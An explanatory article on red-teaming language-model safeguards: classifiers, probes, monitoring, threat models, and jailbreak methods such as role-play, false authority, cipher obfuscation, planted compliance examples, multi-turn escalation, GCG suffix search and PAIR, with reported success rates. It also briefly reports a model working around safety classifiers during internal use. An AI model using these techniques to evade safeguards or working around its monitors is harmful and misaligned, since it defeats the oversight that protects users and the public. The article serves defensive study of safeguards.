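# Red teaming AI safeguards: attack methods, human and automated testers, and when to start testing

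## What AI safeguards are and how red teams test them

AI safeguards are measures that keep people from using a model's dangerous abilities for serious harm. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to language models that can find security flaws, write software and troubleshoot laboratory work. These skills can help criminals as well as network defenders, and people trying to grow a pathogen as well as vaccine researchers, so developers add safeguards. Red teaming means attacking those safeguards on behalf of the developer or an outside evaluator to learn where they fail and how much work it takes to bypass them.

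The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, describes three kinds of safeguards in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards limit what a user can get out of a model, access safeguards keep dangerous users away from it altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as attackers learn.

### The path of one harmful request

A company that runs a model on its own servers can run checks before, during and after each answer. It can use these checks when, for example, a user asks for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) to sabotage a water utility's control system. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone who downloads them can run the model without those checks.

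The first barrier is a check on who the user is. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical developer, meaning a structured argument that risk stays below a stated level. The developer verifies identities, so a user who loses one account has trouble opening another. Identity checks can also widen access. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals a more permissive configuration, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026. The person in the example has an ordinary account, so the ordinary limits apply.

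Next the request goes to an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that scores how dangerous the text is and can block it. Deciding what to block is difficult because defenders write exploits too. For Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block all prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of physical facilities. The water-utility request falls into this group. For now, the classifiers should also block high-risk dual-use work, such as exploit development. They allow much low-risk dual-use work but still block a large fraction of it, and they should allow benign work, such as debugging.

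Developers deliberately block some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of blocked requests around the dangerous ones, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only material that was probably harmless anyway. The margin causes over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests, and Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

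If the classifier passes the request, the model begins to process it. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations instead of the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google DeepMind runs in its Gemini models. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activations *x* by a list of learned weights *w*, averages the products over all *n* tokens, (*w·x*₁ + … + *w·x*ₙ)/*n*, and raises a flag when the average exceeds a threshold. One dangerous paragraph in a long harmless document barely moves that average, so the improved designs use the highest-scoring token or short run of tokens instead.

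Probes take little extra compute because they reuse activations the model already computes. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, to a full language model. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars are wide. The combination did little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

The model itself may also refuse harmful requests. In refusal training, the developer trains it to turn these down while still answering legitimate ones. OpenAI can also switch on a second, stricter boundary in Astra that rules out most dual-use security help for accounts OpenAI considers risky.

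If the model starts to comply, an output classifier scores the answer as it is generated. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that an answer in coded language could look harmless to the output classifier in Anthropic's earlier system, which scored answers without the question. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. Red teamers then found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That is about half the rate, although two is a small number to base a rate on. In Astra, OpenAI uses activation classifiers that pause the answer midway while a second check determines whether the content is harmful. When Anthropic's classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the user is notified and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8,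 answers instead.

The company can still act after the conversation ends. OpenAI escalates accounts that pass a risk threshold to automated and sometimes human review, and may restrict or ban them. Offline monitoring, the later analysis of stored conversations, can detect a harmful project that a user has split into innocent-looking pieces. The company must keep the conversations to do this. Anthropic, for example, requires Fable 5 users to accept 30-day data retention, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

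Developers also patch safeguards after attacks succeed. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding work. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that patches faster, retraining its model and classifiers on newly discovered attacks every 24 hours.

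How much protection these layers provide together depends on whether they fail on the same requests. If refusal training and a classifier each miss one harmful request in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when their mistakes are independent, but one in ten does when they always miss the same requests. The title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) suggests that the overlap is large. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites a measurement by Karne (2026), in which monitors flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times more often than answered ones. That range runs from slight overlap to serious overlap, which Karne attributes to explicit wording triggering both refusals and monitors. To reduce the overlap, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues also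 found that probes and text classifiers seem to pick up partly different signals. A diagram of a product's safeguards doesn't show how much overlap remains, so someone has to attack the product to find out.

### What counts as red teaming

The term "red team" comes from Cold War military simulations in the United States, in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team played the home side. Computer security adopted the term for specialists who break into a network with its owner's permission. The National Security Agency played that role in a 1997 Defense Department exercise called Eligible Receiver. AI developers borrowed the term from computer security, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, a 2023 explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

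The term "red teaming" has no settled meaning in AI. In December 2024 CSET held a workshop on AI testing with people from universities, government and companies. Most participants agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, in which testers try to make the system fail. Some practitioners disagree, because the term now also covers safety tests that don't simulate an adversary. The participants knew of no settled best practices. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) had already complained in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that it was unclear what the term meant or what role the practice could play in regulation.

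Definitions of red teaming also vary in scope. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes the search for flaws in data, infrastructure and applications. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes red teamers as people who act as adversaries and probe a system's safety mechanisms. This narrower definition is the useful one for misuse safeguards, provided it covers programs as well as people.

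CSET found the line between red teaming and capability evaluation especially blurred, with many people using the terms interchangeably. But the two have different purposes. A capability evaluation measures what a model could do without safeguards, so testers often use a helpful-only model, a version that the developer trained to answer every request. Anthropic tested both a helpful-only version and the fully trained version of Claude Opus 5 on influence campaigns. The helpful-only version fell well short of running an operation by itself, and the fully trained version refused the tasks. Only the first result is evidence of the model's limits, and it isn't evidence that the fully trained version would keep refusing under attack.

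SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested both Astra's capabilities and its safeguards. It ran the capability tests with OpenAI's production classifiers off. To test the safeguards, it used a test called BioTIER, in which the protected system refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3 per cent of the benign ones.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions put to every model in the same form, which makes the results easy to produce and compare. The questions can be attacks, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs or series of inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI, for example, keeps a set of prompts that attacker models wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and counts how many of them Astra refuses. A red teamer can adapt to the target by reading a refusal and changing the next attempt, while the attacks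 in a benchmark stay the same.

CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and related tools and found that most of the testing tools run a fixed set of prompts through a fixed pipeline. These tools are convenient, and some calculate an attack success rate, the share of tests in which the attack works. However, they may miss failures that appear only over several turns of conversation.

Even a skilled, adaptive red team can miss a weakness, so failed attacks don't prove that a safeguard is sound, however many there are, although a single successful attack does prove that a weakness exists. CSET's account of the workshop therefore treats results as a snapshot of what happened under particular conditions, and warns against reading "we red-teamed this model" as an assurance of safety.

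### Threat models and access

The conditions of a red-team test start with the threat model, which describes the system, the ways it might fail and the people who might make it fail. CSET compares choosing a threat model to deciding how to test a bank vault. A bank worried about burglars would give its red team lockpicks and rope, while one worried about someone talking their way in would provide personnel files. A team with the wrong equipment may wrongly report that the vault is secure.

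A threat model for misuse safeguards has to state what the attacker knows and what resources they have. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who works for more than two weeks towards causing large-scale harm. Their red team must be more competent on average than this novice and at least as well equipped. OpenAI's biological threat models range from a novice pursuing a known pathogen to an expert pursuing a new one, and include state programmes and insiders. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also considers users who spread a project across several accounts and attackers who take over a trusted customer's account. A jailbreak that takes a specialist a month to build might deter a lone novice but would be little obstacle to a state.

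Access matters as much as skill, and there are three standard levels:

- **White-box access** means having the model's weights. The attacker can read activations, calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output, and alter the network itself. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors* cites 2024 work that found a single direction in a model's activations whose removal also removes refusal. Anyone has this level of access to a model with published weights, and so does a thief who steals private ones.
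- **Black-box access with output scores** hides the inside of the model but supplies numbers along with the text, such as the probability of each possible next word or a classifier's danger score. Even a failed attempt then shows whether it came closer than the last.
- **Black-box access to text only** is the position of an ordinary user, who sees an answer or a refusal and has to guess at the reason.

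Real arrangements often fall in between. The four private firms that attacked Astra's safeguards had what OpenAI calls grey-box access, meaning they could see which stage of the defences had blocked an attempt. Much of OpenAI's internal red teaming went further, using confidential safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. Testers with this much information should find weaknesses sooner than outsiders would, so the time they take is a poor estimate of how long a real attacker would need.

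### When testing can take place

NVIDIA's AI red team divides the life of a machine-learning system into eight phases, from first discussions to retirement. Those phases suit machine learning in general, but for a hosted language model with safeguards, it helps to divide the time by what a red team has available to test.

| Stage | What exists to attack |
|---|---|
| Design | Plans: the threat model, the intended safeguards, the choice of data and infrastructure |
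| Training checkpoints | Saved copies of an unfinished model, often with little or no refusal training, and the machines that store them |
| Safety training | A model that refuses, without classifiers around it |
| Assembly of the full system | Model, classifiers, probes and account rules working together in a test environment |
| Internal deployment | The system in use by the developer's own staff, with company tools and permissions |
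| Limited release | The system in the hands of selected outsiders, and the vetting that selected them |
| General release | The public product, with sign-up, bans, offline monitoring and patching in operation |
| Later updates | A changed model or changed safeguards, facing attackers who know the earlier version |

At the design stage, red teams can work through attacks on paper. NVIDIA suggests tabletop exercises, in which a team talks through an incident such as a user who consistently gets past the content filters. Once checkpoints exist, testers can run the model itself. SecureBio, for example, received pre-release copies of Astra, including a helpful-only one. After safety training, a red team can attack the model's refusals alone, as OpenAI did when it measured Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the production safeguards. Some other layers have to be built later. OpenAI trains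 new activation classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

Internal deployment carries a risk even without a malicious user, because the model itself may act against its restrictions. OpenAI restricted the use of Astra for an initial period before giving more of its staff access to it as a coding agent. While monitoring its own use of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers. These and a few related behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored.

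Limited and general release can happen on the same day. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms: Fable 5 for everyone, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI instead staggered its release by ability. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity functions first. Once a product is public, outsiders attack it, invited or not. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can report jailbreaks of Fable 5.

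Updates can make safeguards stricter or looser. After the Amazon report, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked more requests. Two months after launch, the company loosened its biology safeguards, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 85 per cent fewer cases in which a biology question sends the user to a weaker model.

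## Attack techniques written by people: role-play, disguise and gradual escalation

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began posting jailbreaks for it on social media. Many were plain English prompts developed by trial and error. Writing one requires no code and no access beyond a text box, so even the novice in Clymer and colleagues' threat model could write one or copy someone else's. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, has catalogued 67 techniques. The best-known hand-written ones use five ideas: a fictional role, a false claim of authority, a disguise for the request, planted examples of compliance, and slow escalation over a conversation.

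### Two ways safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why these attacks succeed. Researchers still use these reasons as categories, for instance in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

One cause is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. In one attack, the user tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model can then refuse only by ignoring a harmless instruction or by following the phrase with a refusal, which almost never happens in ordinary text. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 7 of 32 requests under this attack, and to only 2 when the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting.

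The other cause is mismatched generalisation, which means that safety training covers only some of the many skills a model learns in its first, much larger round of training. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, but had probably never practised refusing requests written in it. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, it complied with 11 of the 32 requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked this vulnerability because it mostly failed to understand the encoded text. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem, and that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter has to be able to read Base64 to flag a harmful request written in it.

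They could test the commercial models only from outside, so their evidence for the two causes was indirect. Later researchers have looked inside open models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to start a refusal. This helps explain why jailbreaks that make the model begin its answer with an agreeable phrase are so effective. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) traced one such jailbreak to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another.

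A jailbroken model may still recognise that a request is harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found two distinct directions in a model's activations, one for judging a request harmful and one for refusing it. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without changing the judgement of harm. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, then compared three kinds of attack on two small open models. A persona prompt left the harm signal intact but suppressed refusal, which looks like competing objectives. A request hidden in computer code suppressed both signals, which looks like mismatched generalisation. Requests reworded by another model lowered the harm signal and succeeded even though the refusal signal stayed active, which neither cause predicts.

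In all three cases the harm signal reappeared while the model was writing its answer, though more weakly for the code attack. By then the model was already answering instead of refusing. A monitor that reads the answer, or the activations that produced it, therefore has something to detect even when the prompt looked innocent.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, doubt that any single explanation will cover every jailbreak, because a trick that works for requests about violence may fail for requests about hacking. They searched for the fewest internal changes that would turn a particular successful jailbreak back into a refusal, and needed six on average in a Llama model. Nearly all of this work uses fairly small open models, so it may not carry over to the largest commercial ones.

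### Role-play and fiction

In a role-play attack, the user asks the model to play a character who has no rules, or places the harmful request inside a story, game or hypothetical case. Staying in character or finishing the scene then looks like a legitimate task. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) describes this as a change of priorities that puts completing the task above safety.

Early persona prompts were crude but effective. The most popular one that Wei and colleagues tried worked on 24 of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4. It never worked on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. But the training had taught Claude to refuse the persona itself, even when it came with a harmless control question. An attacker could switch to another method, and each of the 32 harmful requests got through with at least one of the other attacks.

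Stock personas have since lost most of their effectiveness. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in November 2026. Persona prompts drew at least partly harmful answers 14.0 per cent of the time, compared with 7.7 per cent for plain harmful requests and 53.4 per cent for requests with a hypothetical, fictional or educational framing. Most of the answers to this last group were only partly harmful. The grader was one of the seven models tested, and the researchers had not checked its grades against human judgement.

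*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives the best recent figures for leading commercial models. An uncensored model rewrote each of 7,826 harmful requests persuasively, using appeals to authority, role-play and hypotheticals. It got one try at each request and never saw the target's reply. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges called the answer harmful. The attack succeeded on 3.00 per cent of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42 per cent to Claude Fable 5 and 7.63 per cent to the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increase. Even so, a developer can't assume that resistance to a framing carries over from one version to the next.

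New kinds of fiction can also get past safeguards much more often than familiar ones. For *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short cyberpunk stories with a harmful procedure hidden in the plot, then asked models for a literary analysis of each story. In explaining the plot, the model reconstructs the procedure. The average success rate across 26 models was 71.3 per cent, ranging from about a third for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3 Max. The rate was 95 per cent for manipulation and 51.5 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, where developers have probably trained hardest. The 71.3 per cent average is somewhat uncertain because the table that breaks it down by risk is labelled as covering only the ten best-performing prompts.

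The resistant models turned down the analysis in general terms or gave a minimal answer, and rarely pointed out the harmful material in the story. They may have been reacting to the oddness of the request rather than its meaning, in which case a less odd version could get through.

Role-play mainly tests refusal training. The simplest defence is a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests however the user frames them. In Niloy and Rahaman's test, this cut the success of role-play and disguise attacks from 50 to 10 per cent on one model and from 45 to 5 per cent on another. They used only 20 prompts per model and a crude scoring rule, and did not measure how many harmless requests the instruction blocked. Chua and colleagues instead retrained models to refuse reliably when they recognise harm. This reduced average success across four attacks more than fourfold without making the models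 refuse more harmless requests. An output classifier is a further defence, since working instructions for causing harm are just as recognisable when a fictional character recites them.

### False authority

A user can make a suspicious request look like part of somebody's job by claiming to be a doctor, a police officer or a security tester, or by telling the model to act as one. A bolder approach is to impersonate the developer with text that looks like an official instruction to switch off the safeguards.

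The imitation can work because a language model receives everything as one stream of text. Special markers show which parts come from the developer, the user or an outside document, but the model also picks up on how each part is written. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that when the markers and the writing style disagree, style dominates. The model then internally treats text written in the style of a more trusted speaker as though it came from that speaker. Bare commands to drop the rules now have little effect, even on small models. In Niloy and Rahaman's test, they succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as asking directly.

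Developers counter fake instructions by training models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and to rank any text the user pastes in below both. False claims about the user are harder to counter, because anyone can type a job title and the model has no way to check it. Developers have to verify such claims outside the conversation, through identity checks like OpenAI's, so a red team testing this family of attacks should attack the vetting process as well as the model.

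### Disguised requests

Obfuscation changes how a request looks while keeping its meaning recoverable. The attacker may encode the text, misspell or split up sensitive words, translate the request into a language with little safety training data, or hide it in computer code. Attackers can also use pictures if the model accepts them, and *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies the same two causes to these models. Disguise challenges the input classifier most, because it may be unable to decode requests that the larger main model can.

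For the attack to work, the main model also has to understand the disguise. When Wei and colleagues used ROT13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, GPT-4 gave unclear or off-topic responses to 62 per cent of requests and Claude v1.3 to 91 per cent. These requests got past the models' refusal training, but the responses were of no use to an attacker.

Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured it at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks, most of them written by experienced red teamers and 19 based on ciphers. They applied each jailbreak to science questions with known answers to measure how much it reduced accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its normal score on average, while Opus 4.6, allowed to think at length, lost 7.7 per cent. In the transcripts they read,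 correct answers were closely associated with successful decoding, and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku could not. Accuracy fell more on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on questions that needed only recall.

Some complex ciphers got between 52 and 92 per cent of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifier, but they also reduced the model's ability by about a third. For now, that loss is a real obstacle to someone who needs reliable instructions, but it shrinks as models improve, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on it in a safety case. Role-play and other attacks without ciphers already reduce the stronger models' ability very little.

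Measured success rates for obfuscation vary widely. Niloy and Rahaman found a rate of 62.3 per cent, the highest of their five attack families, but their grader rated only 7.1 per cent of the answers fully harmful, and a first check by a human labeller found much less harm than the grader had. Franco tried six fixed templates, including encodings, split-up text and a stock persona, on each of his 7,826 requests. They succeeded in 0.17 per cent of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04 per cent on Fable 5. Much of the gap between the studies comes from differences in the age and size of the models and in how strictly each study counted success. Well-known disguises are nearly useless against the best-defended models. This finding doesn't cover the more elaborate ciphers that specialists keep devising, which Zhu and colleagues' evasion figures suggest are more effective.

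A defender can decode the text before classifying it, or reword every prompt before the model sees it. In Niloy and Rahaman's small test, rewording cut the attack success rate from 45 to 5 per cent on one model, but on another, successful attacks rose from 10 prompts in 20 to 12. Scoring the request and the answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, is more promising, because an answer is only useful to attackers if they can understand it.

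### Planted examples of compliance

Language models learn from patterns in the prompt. Given three labeled reviews and a fourth without a label, a model will label the fourth. An attacker can exploit this by filling the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adding the real question at the end. The model's tendency to continue the pattern competes with its training to refuse. In 2023, a version of this attack worked on 17 of 32 requests to GPT-4 and on none of the requests to Claude v1.3. It was also among the fixed templates that almost always failed in Franco's test.

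In a closely related attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer, which is possible where a provider lets users do so. This targets the few opening tokens where refusal training is strongest. The provider can withdraw the option, but only for a model it runs itself. *ShallowDefend* (2026) tries to remove the weakness by training the model to assess a request and record a decision before it answers, so that safety no longer depends on the first words of a refusal.

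Long prompts full of examples are also hard for classifiers and probes, since the real question may be one line among thousands. Probes that score a text by its worst short passage, like Kramár and colleagues' improved designs, work better here than probes that average over the whole text.

### Why attackers combine techniques

A single technique usually overcomes only one obstacle. A persona may get past the refusal training but leave the request readable to the input classifier, while a cipher may hide the request from the classifier without making the model more likely to comply. Wei and colleagues got GPT-4 to give harmful answers to 30 of 32 requests by combining several simple attacks, none of which had worked on more than 12 alone. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of techniques, so developers can't train against all of them.

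In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) attacked gpt-oss-20b, a small open OpenAI model. They report that success rose from one of seven categories of harm to five (14.3 to 71.4 per cent) when they combined three devices, including an expert persona. The other two devices did just as well without the persona. The researchers think the extra tasks overload the model until it neglects safety, but they didn't test this directly.

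In other cases, adding a second technique can make an attack less successful. *Poisoned Skills* (2026) started with a persona attack that succeeded 44.8 per cent of the time on average across seven models. Adding invisible characters barely changed the rate (43.4 per cent), but spelling words phonetically reduced it to 30.1 per cent. Zhu and colleagues also found that the more text a jailbreak adds to a prompt, the worse the answers tend to be. A red team should test techniques separately and in combination, and check the quality of the answers.

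### Escalation over several turns

The attacks described so far can fit into one message, but escalation spreads the attempt over a conversation. The user begins with an innocent question on a nearby topic and moves towards the harmful one in small steps, often by asking the model to expand on something it has just written. No single message looks alarming, and the earlier answers make the next one seem like a natural continuation. Microsoft researchers named a well-known version Crescendo in 2024. A refusal does little to stop the attacker, since it shows which request went too far and the next message can try a different approach.

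Gradual escalation tests any safeguard that judges messages one at a time, and it tests whether the model keeps track of where a conversation is heading. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which conversations written by people succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time on a standard set of harmful requests.

The broadest recent comparison comes from Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need them. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five developers. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and, on average, about 466 attacks within longer conversations in which the attacker could adapt. The attacks' success rate ranged across models from 2.19 to 64.91 per cent for single prompts and from 7.89 to 88.30 per cent in conversations.

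| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally safe on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in conversations. All three Amazon Nova models, by contrast, failed less often under multi-turn attack than on single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of all 15. The two Grok rows are the same model with reasoning off and on, and turning it on roughly halved its multi-turn failures.

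The study's design limits what we can conclude from these figures about the effect of conversation itself. The single prompts came from a fixed bank that Cisco had chosen partly for being effective, while the conversations used a separate set of attacks. Differences between the two sets of results may partly reflect different requests, which could be why the Nova models seem to do better in conversations. Cisco also counted about five attacks per conversation. Attacks in the same conversation are not independent, so the true uncertainty is wider than the published margins, though probably not wide enough to explain the increase for GPT-5.4. Cisco tested the models without the content filters and system prompts of a finished product, so the results mostly reflect the models' own refusals.

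Conley and Chang also divided the conversations by strategy. Role-play had the highest average success rate, at 29.89 per cent, and the Crescendo style had the lowest, at 20.04 per cent, a gap of about 10 percentage points. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 90 points apart, so the model mattered far more than the strategy.

The models Cisco tested are now at least one generation old. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer exchanges. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. This is another sign that single-turn and multi-turn tests measure different things.

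The natural defence is to score the whole conversation. An earlier Cisco study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), recommended context-aware safeguards and monitoring for unusual interactions. An attacker can get around a conversation-level check by starting a new chat for each step, so offline monitoring has to detect the attack.

### When the story or the job is real

Novelists write about poisoners, nurses need to know which doses are dangerous, and security testers write exploits for a living. Their prompts can match an attacker's word for word, so even a skilled reader of prompts won't always be able to tell them apart. Attackers also exploit skills that customers pay for. F5's *Adversarial Tales*, a July 2026 article from another security vendor, points out that businesses want models to extract steps from a text and analyse documents against a framework, which is what the cyberpunk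 stories require.

A reasonable way to handle fiction is to judge the answer by what it would let a reader do outside the story. A thriller may need a frightened chemist and a plausible laboratory, but it almost never needs quantities and temperatures that work, so a model can write the scene without them. OpenAI moved in this direction with GPT-5 in August 2025, when it replaced refusal-based training with "safe-completion", which aims for the most helpful answer that is still safe. Several research groups still reported jailbreaks, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*.

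That approach helps security testers much less, because they need the exploit to work. The developer has to either verify their identity or accept turning away some honest professionals, as Anthropic does with exploit development on Fable 5. But students, freelancers and people in countries with poor records may have trouble proving who they are.

Red teams can at least measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that involve role-play. For every attack that uses a story or a professional role, they can send a harmless request with the same story or role and record whether the model answers it. Wei and colleagues did this in 2023 with a single control question, which showed that Claude's perfect score against role-play attacks came partly from refusing the role-play itself.

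## How programs generate attacks automatically

Automated red teaming can try hundreds of thousands of jailbreaks on one model, then repeat the whole test on the next. It can search through more combinations of wording, framing and disguise than human testers, who write jailbreaks one at a time, could cover.

### The loop that most methods share

Most methods repeat the same four steps. The program proposes one or more attacks, scores the target's responses, selects the best candidates, and updates how it generates the next attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop as the structure of most adaptive attacks, including those by human red teams. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used it to get past 12 published defences.

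Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that discusses a detective novel and has told it never to reveal the murderer. A red-teaming program tries to extract the name, and a grader scores each reply from 0 (no help) to 10 (the name is clear).

In the first round the program proposes three messages. One asks for the name outright and another asks for it in verse. The chatbot refuses both, so each scores 0. The third asks which characters appear in the last chapter, and the chatbot lists five of the eight, which scores 4. The program keeps the third message and passes it, with the reply and the score, to the model that writes the proposals.

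In the second round, that model writes three more questions about who appears where. Two get vague replies, which score 3 and 4. The other asks who attends the wedding in the epilogue. The chatbot names every guest, and only one surviving character is missing from the list. The grader gives this reply a 9, and the program stops. The publisher has learned that its chatbot withholds the name but reveals facts that let a reader work it out.

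The score of 4 in the first round was important because it pointed to a promising direction. If the chatbot had refused all three messages in the same words, every candidate would have scored 0 and the second round would have been guesswork. The main families of methods differ in how much information they can get from a failed attempt, which depends largely on their access to the target.

### Gradient search over tokens

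An attacker with the model's weights learns the most from each attempt. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, leaves a harmful request as it is and searches for a string of tokens to add after it. Like some hand-written jailbreaks, this string should make the model begin its answer with an agreeable phrase, in this case one that repeats the request. If *q* is the request, *s* the added suffix and *t* the agreeable opening, GCG looks for the suffix that minimises

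loss(*s*) = −log P(*t* | *q* + *s*)

where P is the probability that the model gives to that opening. If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the loss falls from 6.9 to 0.7. The model can refuse outright every time while the loss is falling, so GCG can measure progress long before any attack works.

Each step changes one token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows 640,000 single swaps, too many to test. GCG therefore uses the gradient, a calculation of how the loss responds to small changes in the input, to estimate which swaps are likely to lower the loss. The estimate is rough because replacing a token is not a small change. So the program samples 512 of the likely swaps, runs the model on each, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss.

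Zou and colleagues ran this for 500 steps of 512 queries each, a total of 256,000 queries for one 20-token suffix. At one message per second, sending that many would take about three days. But the attacker runs these queries on their own copy of the model, so they need only computing time, and no provider can notice the attempt or close the account.

To find a suffix that works on many requests, GCG adds up the losses for all of them. One suffix trained on 25 harmful requests worked on 98 of 100 new ones for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and on 84 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes trained on open models also worked on some closed ones. When the researchers tried several suffixes on each request, they succeeded on 86.6 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9 per cent to GPT-4 and 2.1 per cent to Claude 2. They suspect the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's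 answers. Success on the closed models rose during the first half of a search and then began to fall, as the suffix became too closely fitted to the models it was trained on.

GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish, which makes them easy to detect. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is and blocks the most improbable ones. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which such a filter completely defeated GCG. Nasr and colleagues still found gradient methods such as GCG unreliable in 2025, and they generally recommend searching over ordinary text.

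### Attacker models that rewrite prompts

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR, needs only the text of the target's answers. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge model decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker gets the prompt, answer and verdict, assesses what went wrong and writes a new version. Each version starts a new conversation with the target, so PAIR differs from the gradual escalation that human attackers use.

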